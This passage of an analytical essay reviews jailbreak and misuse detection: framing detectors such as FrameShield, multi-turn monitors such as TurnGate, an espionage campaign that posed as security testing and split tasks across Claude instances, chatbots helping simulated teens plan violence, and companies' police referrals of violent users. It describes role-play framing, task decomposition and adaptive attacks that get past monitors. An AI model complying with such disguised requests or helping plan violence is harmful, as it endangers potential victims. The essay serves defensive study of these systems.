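Farzam and colleagues try to separate the goal from the framing by using contrastive pairs, which are prompts that share one and differ in the other. Two prompts might both seek a guide to cheating in exams, one for a film script and the other for a science-fiction story. Another pair might share the film script framing, with one prompt asking about cheating and the other about protecting creative work from piracy. They built 6,269 prompts, which gave them 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing.

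They used the pairs to train ReDAct, a small network that they attach to a language model without changing the model itself. ReDAct converts the model's activations into two lists of numbers, a goal vector and a framing vector. Its training minimises a sum of penalties:

L = L(contrastive) + λ₁L(overlap) + λ₂L(reconstruction)

The contrastive penalty is high when two prompts with the same goal get dissimilar goal vectors, or when two prompts with the same framing get dissimilar framing vectors. The overlap penalty is high when a prompt's goal and framing vectors point in similar directions. The reconstruction penalty is high when the two vectors lose information needed to rebuild the original activations. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the overlap and reconstruction penalties.

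The separation is only partial. For Llama-3-8B, differences in goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal vector. But they also accounted for 18% of the variation in the framing vector, only slightly less than the 22% due to differences in framing.

Farzam and colleagues argue that the goal and framing of a prompt cannot be completely separated, and they never aimed to do so. If the two were fully independent, any goal could be combined with any framing to make a fluent prompt. In practice, many combinations are absurd, so the framing gives some information about the goal.

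### When the disguise is the signal

FrameShield, the detector that Farzam and colleagues built on ReDAct, uses the framing vector to check whether a prompt's framing is unusual. A detector could instead use the goal vector to check whether the goal is harmful. FrameShield learns what is normal from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose score lies beyond the 95th percentile, so it should flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

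FrameShield flags prompts but doesn't answer them, so Farzam and colleagues report its accuracy rather than an attack success rate. They tested it on eight models. On their own collection of prompts, its accuracy was 58% to 82% when it read the final layer, and 74% to 94% when it read the layer that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in each model. The accuracy of JBShield, an earlier detector, was 59% to 75%.

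The false-alarm rate may sometimes have been far above the intended 5%. On Llama2-7B, the final-layer version of FrameShield had an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70. If half the test prompts were harmful, those figures imply that it caught nearly all of them but also flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones. The same calculation for Llama-3-8B gives a false-alarm rate of about 4%, but there FrameShield caught only about two-thirds of the harmful prompts.

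FrameShield's results are evidence against the analogy with threat assessment. The Secret Service wants investigators to look past how someone comes across and find out what he is doing. FrameShield isn't designed to detect what the user wants, but it still catches many jailbreaks because people who disguise a request tend to write in a recognisable way.

One could reply that building an elaborate story is itself conduct. An investigator takes more interest in a man who visits a politician's home for no obvious reason, and a detector might likewise treat a simple question wrapped in three layers of fiction as more suspicious. But the investigator then asks why the man was there, and there may be a good answer. FrameShield only measures how far a prompt departs from a sample of normal ones. This makes it more like the airport officer who picks out a nervous passenger, and it is likely to flag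 people with honest reasons for an odd framing, such as novelists and game designers.

FrameShield also probably does not rely on framing alone. Its framing vector contains a good deal of information about the goal, and some harmless prompts in the collection have the same kind of framing as the jailbreaks. A detector that used only the framing could not easily tell these prompts from the jailbreaks.

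Another experiment also suggests that FrameShield's accuracy depends on the goal as well as the framing. Farzam and colleagues left some categories of goal, such as fraud, out of the harmless prompts used to define normal, then tested FrameShield on those categories. With the best layer, accuracy fell from 94% to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna-13B, but rose from 76% to 83% on Llama-3-8B.

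The email tester would probably get past FrameShield, because he gives an ordinary reason in an ordinary sentence. So would the thief.

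## Does a pattern across messages reveal what one message hides?

A thief can send the same first message as the email tester but is less likely to send the same follow-ups, because the tester has an exercise to plan, run and report on, while the thief only wants something that will fool people. Both must keep deciding what to ask for next, so a conversation is closer to behaviour than a single prompt.

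The notation used for single prompts also covers this case. If U is what the user means to do, X₁ is his first message and X₂ is his second, then:

I(U; X₁, X₂) ≥ I(U; X₁)

A second message can't reduce the information available about the user's plans, but it adds none if a tester and a thief would be equally likely to send it.

### What the email tester does next

The order of a user's requests is only weak evidence of intent. A tester might ask how often to run such exercises, or whether to warn managers, before asking for the message, while a thief would probably start with the message. But many testers would probably start there too, because the message is the part they find hard to write, and a patient thief could easily ask a few dull questions first.

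Escalation can be more informative. Suppose a user asks how fraudulent emails work, then asks for an example, then asks for a version that a company's spam filter won't catch. Someone testing employees can usually get the IT department to let the message through, so the last request fits a thief better, although some testers want to test the filter too. But people also move from general to specific questions when they are learning about a subject, so a detector that treated all escalation as suspicious would flag many students.

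The user's reaction to a refusal may be more useful. Suppose the model won't write a ready-to-send email for a security test but offers to explain how companies run these tests. A real tester might accept the offer or explain who approved the test, while a thief might ask for the same email as part of a novel. Honest people also reword requests, especially when a model has misunderstood them, so rewording is weak evidence of bad intent. But asking for exactly the same text while changing the stated purpose is much stronger evidence.

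A user may also drift from his stated purpose, as the tester does when he asks for a version for a bank's customers. In the earlier invented figures, that request raised the probability that he was a thief from 0.1% to 17%.

*TRACE* (2026), a defence for long conversations, uses similar reasoning. It picks out cues from the dialogue so far, scores two competing hypotheses, and chooses its response based on the scores.

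### When harmless questions add up

Some attackers never put their whole goal into one message. They split it into questions that each look harmless, then combine the answers. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, tried to identify the moment when such a conversation becomes dangerous. They call it the closure turn, where a turn is one message and the reply to it:

t* = min{t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1}

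Here xₜ is everything in the conversation up to turn t, including the reply the model has drafted but not sent. Suff equals 1 if that information would be enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal g, and 0 otherwise. The closure turn t* is the first turn at which Suff equals 1, and a harmless conversation has no closure turn.

The definition includes the draft reply because the same questions can be safe or dangerous depending on how the model answers. If the model gives only general guidance, the user may never learn enough to do harm.

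Shen and colleagues built TurnGate, a monitor that checks each draft reply before the user sees it. TurnGate either passes the draft or replaces it with a refusal, which ends the conversation. It isn't given the user's intent, so it has to judge from the conversation whether the reply would complete something harmful.

To get training material, the researchers had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacker adapted its questions to the replies it received and stopped when a language model judged that the attacker had learned enough. They generated 20 conversations for each goal, and another 8,000 from 400 harmless questions that used similar technical vocabulary. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pass every reply before the closure turn and block the one that would complete the harm. Training penalised a premature block less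 the closer it came to the closure turn.

The table compares TurnGate with some of the alternatives on conversations that weren't used to train any of the monitors. The last three columns divide up the harmful conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations never blocked | Blocked at the closure turn | Blocked too early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
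| Same small model, trained only on labels for whole conversations | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading messages and replies | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the user's messages only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Intention Analysis, using GPT-5.2 | 75.2% | 20.3% | 17.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama Guard, a standard safety filter | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the harmful conversations in time, but half of those blocks came too early. An early block refuses information that isn't yet dangerous and that an honest person might have asked for.

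TurnGate also blocked about one in six harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues chose these conversations to resemble harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But the one-in-six rate matters for people like the email tester, whose honest requests look suspicious. If the million senders in the earlier invented example all had conversations like the ones in this test, TurnGate would stop about 820 of the 1,000 thieves and about 166,000 honest testers.

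The reason TurnGate does better than the alternatives is less clear. Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to see the draft reply. But when GPT-5.2 could read the replies as well as the user's messages, it missed far more harmful conversations, though it also blocked fewer harmless ones. Training on the exact turn to block seems to account for more of TurnGate's success. When the same small model was trained only to recognise harmful conversations as a whole, it usually blocked them too early and also blocked 39% of the harmless ones.

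One of the harmful conversations concerns a website for stealing cryptocurrency. The user asks about protecting transactions, then about a particular kind of safeguard, then how to build it into a phishing site. TurnGate blocked the reply to the last question, while GPT-5.2 missed that question even when given the replies. But the user openly mentions a phishing site there, so a good filter should have caught the question without the earlier messages.

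A harmless example is harder to judge. A user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking, and his questions gradually lead to gaps in border enforcement. TurnGate let the whole conversation through, which counts as a success because the conversation grew out of a harmless question. But a smuggler could have asked the same questions and read the same answers. As with the email tester's first message, a reader can't tell from this conversation which kind of person is asking.

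TurnGate also missed more harmful conversations on subjects it hadn't been trained on. When Shen and colleagues trained it on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity. When they trained it on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, it missed 41.2%, compared with 11.8% when they trained it on chemistry. The miss rate more than doubled in both cases, though they call the loss moderate.

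The automated attacker also did better when it could react to TurnGate's refusals. It achieved 26% of the test goals with one round of five attempts. With five rounds, it achieved nearly 68%, compared with about 77% when the defence was Intention Analysis.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn is an estimate. It depends on which model does the judging and on what the attacker already knows, since an expert may need only the last piece of information. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) instead used conversations labelled by people to train a moderator that warns the main model of hidden intent, and reported a 51.2% reduction in the attack success rate.

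TurnGate is best suited to harms that require several pieces of information. If the first reply already contains a finished phishing email, the closure turn is the first turn, and the monitor has no earlier pattern to use.

A threat assessor would probably step in sooner than TurnGate is meant to. If a man starts asking how the Governor's bodyguards work, an investigator can talk to him before he knows enough to attack. TurnGate can't do anything that mild, because it can only pass a reply or end the conversation. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent at every turn, and in one version the model can steer a harmful request towards something safer without refusing outright.

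### Working backwards from the reply

In *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs' Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the model's reply as evidence of what the user wanted. Before the main model answers, a request check states the intention behind the message and decides whether to refuse. If the request passes, the main model drafts an answer, and a reply check infers what purpose could have led to that draft. With the film scene about cheating in an exam, the request check might accept the story about the film, but the reply check would identify the draft as a guide to cheating.

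Tong and colleagues tested the defence on 144 jailbreak conversations from a collection written by people. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 1.4%, while the best of seven rival defences reduced it only to 14.1%. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 42.7% to zero, compared with 7.9% for the best rival. The defence also did well against two automated multi-message attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut ActorAttack's success rate from 47% to zero and Crescendo's from 23% to 2%.

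The defence makes little use of the whole conversation, so these results are weaker evidence for reading whole conversations than they appear. In the formulas that Tong and colleagues give, the request check receives only the latest message and the reply check only the latest reply. Earlier messages matter only if they influenced that reply.

Even so, the request check caught most of the ActorAttack attempts, which suggests that those conversations usually contained a message that looked harmful by itself. Many attempts using Crescendo, which steers a model gradually, got past both checks but still failed because the replies had strayed too far from the attacker's original goal to be harmful. The reply check helped most against role-play jailbreaks, which mostly got past the request check.

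Tong and colleagues measured side effects only on a standard set of general questions, where their defence did little damage. SENTINEL also did almost no damage on ordinary questions, but it made models refuse up to a third of borderline ones. Tong and colleagues' defence might make models refuse an honest email tester just as often.

The timing of a reply check also matters. The check in *THRD* (2026) runs only in certain cases, such as late in a conversation, and evaluates a reply after the user has received it. The system uses the result when deciding how to handle the next message. The reasoning is that one slightly helpful reply rarely completes the harm but may show that a conversation is heading the wrong way. Such a check would come too late to stop a thief who got his email in the first reply and left.

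### When the warning signs are in plain view

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, and CNN tested whether widely used chatbots would respond to warning signs that a user had made little effort to hide. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried ten chatbots in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. The fictional users were planning school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the researchers used accounts in the United States and Ireland and analysed more than 700 responses.

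A threat assessor would recognise the pattern in the conversations. The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* describes users who first showed clear signs of mental distress, then asked about past acts of violence, and then about targets and weapons. The researchers also included clues such as racist or antisemitic language.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reported that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Claude was the only chatbot that consistently discouraged the user from violence, doing so in 76% of responses.

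A model can therefore have a worrying pattern of messages in its context and still answer the latest question without taking that pattern into account. Claude's results suggest that this failure was not simply due to the limits of the technology at the time.

But the test can't measure how well any chatbot distinguishes dangerous users from harmless ones. A chatbot that refused every question about weapons or past attacks would have scored perfectly while also turning away history students and worried parents. Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The 700 responses came from 18 scenarios, so they are far from 700 independent tests. The chatbots have also changed since the test.

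### Notes carried between conversations

A user can avoid showing a pattern within one conversation by starting a new conversation. The thief could discuss his company's security exercise on Monday and ask for the bank version on Tuesday, in a chat that doesn't include the earlier story.

OpenAI developed safety summaries to deal with this problem in conversations about violence and self-harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should keep considering it.

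OpenAI tested its updates on conversations designed to imitate high-risk cases. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 16% for harm to others and by 50% for suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, they improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

OpenAI's post doesn't give the underlying rates, so it is hard to tell how safe the model became. If the 52% is a relative improvement, safe responses might have risen from 10% to about 15%, or from 60% to about 91%.

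An outside test later in the year was less encouraging. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a nonprofit's study of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children, including on suicide and self-harm. The researchers judged 41% of the responses harmful, rising to 82% when they used simple techniques to get round the safeguards. The study suggests that many failures can remain after a large relative improvement, but the researchers weren't testing the notes, so it doesn't show whether the notes work.

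OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a note can affect later conversations in which the user says nothing alarming. Users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes in everyday chats, but those chats don't show how the notes affect someone who has been writing a crime novel for a month.

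An investigator's case file similarly lets a new officer see what worried an earlier one. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, recommends a comparable approach for AI systems, in which a monitor keeps the links between its observations, updates its assessment as new messages arrive, and escalates the case for review once the evidence crosses a set threshold.

However, a case file also contains corroboration from relatives, employers and police officers. The notes draw on what the user told ChatGPT, so if the user's story is false, the summary will be too. Investigators keep a file for several years, while OpenAI's notes expire to the benefit of users' privacy. Someone who returns to an old grievance after they expire may therefore look like a new case.

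A good file also records evidence in the subject's favour, such as an employer's confirmation that the man with the pistol had come straight from work. OpenAI designed its notes to record safety concerns, not to serve as a general memory, so if it extended them to fraud, they might record that the email tester had asked for a phishing message but omit his months of questions about training staff.

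As of May 2026, OpenAI had applied these methods only to self-harm and harm to others. The company said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity in future.

### The spies who posed as security testers

The email tester's story has already appeared in a real case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

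The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the overall plan and combined the results across sessions, so the instances doing the work didn't have the wider context.

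According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". The company doesn't explain which signals its systems picked up or how long the campaign had been running. The activity was unusual in scale, with Claude doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and receiving thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected.

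The operators' conduct also conflicted with their story, much as the request about the bank does. Someone testing a company's defences needs to show that he could get in and report how. The operators also had Claude sort the stolen data by its intelligence value, which a tester has little reason to do. Anthropic doesn't say whether this mismatch contributed to the detection, but comparing story with behaviour should reveal this kind of evidence.

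This case supports looking at patterns, but only someone who could connect many sessions could have seen this one. A monitor like TurnGate, which reads one conversation at a time, might have allowed every task. The role-play also kept the operators undetected long enough to launch their campaign, and by then the best chance to prevent it had passed.

It is also only one case, and one that Anthropic caught. Detected campaigns, like the averted school plots, over-represent people who left a lot of evidence. This group left plenty by attacking dozens of organisations at a pace no human could match. A thief who needs only one convincing email would leave almost no evidence.

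## What has happened when AI companies assessed their users for violence?

AI companies already practise a form of threat assessment on their users, to find people who may hurt someone rather than to catch jailbreaks. Several of the users in the public cases wrote openly about violence. The cases still help us judge the analogy with jailbreak detection, because police, courts or later events sometimes revealed things about the user that the company could not have known from the chats.

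### From a flag to a police referral

In the process OpenAI set out in April 2026, software first flags an account or a conversation. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer may dismiss the case, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate it because the user might commit violence. Only a small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

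OpenAI can ban users who break its rules on violence, whether or not it reports them to the police. It may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though they can appeal.

Much of this resembles Secret Service threat assessment. OpenAI says it assumes the best of its users, much as Fein and Vossekuil presume that someone with an odd interest in a politician is harmless, and it does a short review before a long one. But OpenAI's reviewers work mainly from what the user did on ChatGPT. A police unit making a preliminary inquiry can call the person who reported the subject and someone who knows him well, whereas there may be no such person to call when software flags a user.

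OpenAI has made a firmer commitment to report imminent threats to the police. The August 2025 policy quoted by Mother Jones said the company "may" refer such threats, while the 2026 version says that it does. Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI also did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. However, many mass shooters are suicidal, so reviewers who treat self-harm and harm to others separately could miss a connection.

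The process also depends on having enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user who had written extensively about scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for telling the police, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and OpenAI banned the account without contacting them.

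On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives at home and five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed herself. OpenAI began contacting the Canadian police two days later and gave them details of her second ChatGPT account. It said it had discovered the account only after the attack. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that she had evaded detection to create the account.

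Later that month OpenAI announced new criteria for referrals. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. The company had also begun consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would have reported the June 2025 account under the new rules.

OpenAI made that statement after the attack, when it already knew which account the criteria needed to flag. The looser criteria would presumably also have led it to report other people who wrote about gun violence in 2025 and hurt nobody. Without knowing how many such people there were, we cannot tell how much better the new criteria identify dangerous users.

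A more basic problem with the old threshold was that it required violence to be imminent. An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI's leaders may have applied their rule correctly in June 2025. Threat assessors don't require immediate danger to open a case. In the Secret Service's guide, for example, a unit looks into a fired man even though he has no known plan. OpenAI had no comparable step between banning the user and calling the police. Its newer criteria are more flexible about the evidence, but they still concern imminent violence.

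### What other people knew

Several warning signs came before the flagged chats. According to Mother Jones, Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospital treatment and drug abuse, and had left school several years earlier. She had also engaged heavily with violent and extremist material online. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while under the influence of hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point police took guns from the house, but the guns were later returned.

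Nobody appears to have connected all this with the chats. A police officer who knew about the fire and the guns might have read the June messages very differently from a reviewer who knew only the account. The messages might also have given the police a reason to visit again, and they would have had eight months to do so.

It is much less certain that a visit would have prevented the attack. The police had already had contact with the household and had once confiscated guns, but authorities said those guns were not used in the shooting. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that from the outside it looked as though OpenAI could have prevented the deaths, but that he was trying not to rush to judgment. A Canadian commentator put much of the blame on mental health services and the police.

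ChatGPT's part in the attack is also unclear. Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the attacker had relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. But when Mother Jones investigated, none of the June 2025 conversations were public and nobody outside the inquiry knew how she had used the second account. She is known to have described gun violence, which could have been a fantasy, a story, a rehearsal or a plan.

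### Questions without a threat

The man accused of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University in April 2025 had also used ChatGPT. A local television station, WCTV, obtained his conversations. He had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens in court to people who commit school shootings, and asked when the student union would be busiest. About three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to make his gun ready to fire. ChatGPT told him, and offered to adapt the answer if he had a different model of gun.

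None of these questions is a threat. If the man is guilty, he posed a threat without making one to ChatGPT, and a system that searched only for statements of intent would have missed him. The question about the student union is close to attack-related behaviour, because an attacker has to learn where and when to find his victims, but thousands of students who want a quiet lunch might ask the same thing. The question becomes alarming when read with those about suicide and school shooters, though knowing what happened next may make it seem more alarming than it would have at the time.

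The last question came too late for a referral to the police. Even if the software had flagged it at once, a reviewer would have had to read it, decide what it meant and reach the right force within three minutes. Only the model could have intervened in time, by declining to answer.

After hearing about the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI found an account that it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to the police. A year later, Florida opened a criminal investigation into the company. Florida's attorney general said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. OpenAI is also fighting lawsuits over the attack. It argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says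 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company also claims chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

A boy in Finland who stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025 had left a longer record. According to Mother Jones, which cites court documents reported by CNN, he spent nearly four months preparing with ChatGPT's help and made hundreds of queries, including some about mass killings and hiding evidence. A reviewer could have found a pattern in that much material if the software had flagged it. But investigators recovered these conversations because an attack had already happened, so they don't show how many other people ask similar questions over several months and never attack anyone. The Secret Service's original study is weakened by the same gap.

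### The man who said he had guns

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, made his threats openly. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and he soon wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described her hobbies, the places she often went, and a plan to wait for her outside a gym, shoot her if she rejected him and then kill himself. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), he also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, and to have sent her photographs of guns. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI.

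In May, federal agents gave two months of Zhou's messages to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, says a deputy who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. By then Zhou was also threatening the woman's family.

The deputies had the messages, and they also went to see the woman. She told them that Zhou was jealous and controlling, and that she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react. Since then he had kept contacting her, sometimes from numbers generated by apps. She had saved screenshots of his messages, many of them harassing or threatening.

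The visit confirmed that a real woman matched the one he described and that he had acted on his fixation with her outside ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not have confirmed from the chats. The police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone. He received eight years' probation, with no prison sentence and no felony conviction on his record. The Daily Wire reports that the judge accepted the plea deal only because the victim had agreed to it.

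Zhou's lawyer said that his client owned no guns, was not violent and had been through a "difficult mental health episode". A defence lawyer has an obvious reason to say this. But if Zhou owned no guns, the most alarming detail in the chats was false, and it would have led an investigator who believed it to stop presuming him harmless.

The email tester may have made his purpose sound better than it was, while Zhou may have made his sound worse, perhaps to feel powerful or to frighten the woman. A company therefore has reason to be careful with confessions as well as innocent explanations. Sellers' records, a search or a witness could help settle whether Zhou had guns, but a reviewer reading an account has none of these.

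His guilty plea establishes that he stalked and threatened her, which was reason enough for the police to step in, but not that he would have killed her. He had also given himself until the end of the month. If he wrote that in March, as 박 reports, the date had passed weeks before the deputies received the messages. He may never have meant it, or may have put it off. If he had kept to the date, a referral that took this long would have reached local police too late.

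### Only half of the conversation

The records that reached the deputies contained Zhou's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. The same problem arose in a Brazilian case described in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). A 36-year-old farmer allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he planned to kill his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the case to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only what he typed.

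The objection has some merit, because a sentence about killing someone may answer a question the chatbot asked or continue a story it began. Threat assessors interviewed by Mother Jones worry that chatbots repeat a troubled person's ideas back to him and strengthen them, and an investigator can't tell whether that happened without seeing the chatbot's replies. The replies could also count against the user, for instance if the chatbot urged him to get help and he carried on planning. In Zhou's case, the former girlfriend's evidence made the missing replies matter less. Without such a witness, a court might have to judge a user from his messages alone.

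### A diary with a reader

Anthropic has also reported a user. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs who allegedly told Claude, early on 26 September 2026, that she was about to shoot up the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the messages, employees read them, and the company alerted the police, who arrested her at home without incident. Prosecutors can seek up to 15 years in prison for making a written threat of violence.

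Anthropic's rules generally require valid legal process before the company gives user information to a government. There is an exception when the company believes that an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death, and that providing the information without delay may prevent it.

The sheriff said the woman had told officers that she used Claude like a diary. Threat assessors would call her messages leakage, because she addressed them to Claude and not to the sheriff's office. Leakage can be a valuable warning, but people also use diaries to express anger they don't intend to act on. In the first message she said she was going to do it right away, but she was still writing to Claude 20 hours later, so at least that part was not literal. The claim about a new gun made the second message more serious, and the police could check it.

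Anthropic's decision to report this is hard to fault. The messages named a target, described a method and suggested that little time was left, so waiting for more evidence could easily have meant acting too late. But the police could have responded to the danger without a felony charge. Anthropic had evidence that she might need a visit that day, not that she deserved to be prosecuted.

### More than 200 referrals

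OpenAI said on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and in support it linked to news reports of two cases, one of them the farmer's. As Rijo points out, it did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter.

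An arrest is weak evidence that a referral stopped an attack. Zhou and the farmer might have gone on to kill someone, or they might have been making threats they would never have carried out. Police intervened in both cases, so nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in the spring of 2026, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every four million users. Even if every referral had been a mistake, OpenAI would have reported only a tiny share of its innocent users to the police. The base-rate problem therefore mostly affects the earlier stages, in which software flags conversations and employees read them, and OpenAI has published no comparable figures for those. Rare mistakes can still do serious harm, such as when an innocent person spends 54 days in custody.

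The number of dangerous users OpenAI missed is unknown, and either a very good system or a very poor one could produce a total of 200. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and relevant data, but it has not promised to include error rates. The most useful number for outsiders would be the share of investigated referrals in which police found evidence beyond the chats that the user was preparing an attack.

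### Ending chats and pausing accounts

In the same announcement, OpenAI described some milder measures that it expected to introduce within weeks. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will be more cautious about information that could be misused if a user's recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI is also introducing some content limits that apply whatever reason the user gives.

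These measures give OpenAI some options between banning a user and calling the police. Ending a crime writer's chat without warning will annoy him, but it harms him much less than a police visit would, so OpenAI can reasonably act on weaker evidence. However, it has not defined the warning signs, and a novelist who writes about a murder for weeks may well look fixated.

Ending a conversation also differs from threat assessors' usual practice of staying in touch with a worrying person. The chatbot stops helping him, but the company learns less about what he does next. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often work around a ban and keep going. In a recent case, someone who had worked around a ban used a chatbot to produce threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like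 an attempt to limit corporate risk, which left the user free to go to another chatbot.

A pause may be better than a ban in this respect, because it gives the user a reason to return to the same account instead of opening a new one with no history. If OpenAI has kept his earlier messages, it can then compare his new behaviour with them, much as an investigator uses a baseline.

OpenAI can also involve someone who knows the user. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar alerts for pauses. A parent may know that a son has a rifle in his room, or that he is writing a horror story for school. Apart from calling the police, this is the closest OpenAI comes to threat assessment. But the alerts reach only families with linked accounts, and a relative may be one of the people in danger, as two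 were in Tumbler Ridge.

### Who should hear about a worrying user?

The threat assessors interviewed by Mother Jones want information to be shared more freely. Before many mass shootings, a relative, a teacher and a colleague each saw something worrying, but nobody saw all of it. A threat assessment team's job is to gather these observations, and a flagged AI conversation could be one of them. One leader in US law enforcement said that organisations often talk themselves out of reporting because they fear the consequences of being wrong. Reporting is more important for private chats because usually only the AI company can see them, whereas strangers can notice and report an alarming post on social media.

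AI companies may not check some of their users' conversations. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans whose terms largely keep their content from OpenAI. The company reserves the right to monitor those accounts for safety, but an industry source told Mother Jones that it probably wouldn't see if someone began writing about violence on one. A threat assessor in the same article had seen about half a dozen cases involving chatbots, mostly about possible workplace violence in the corporate sector.

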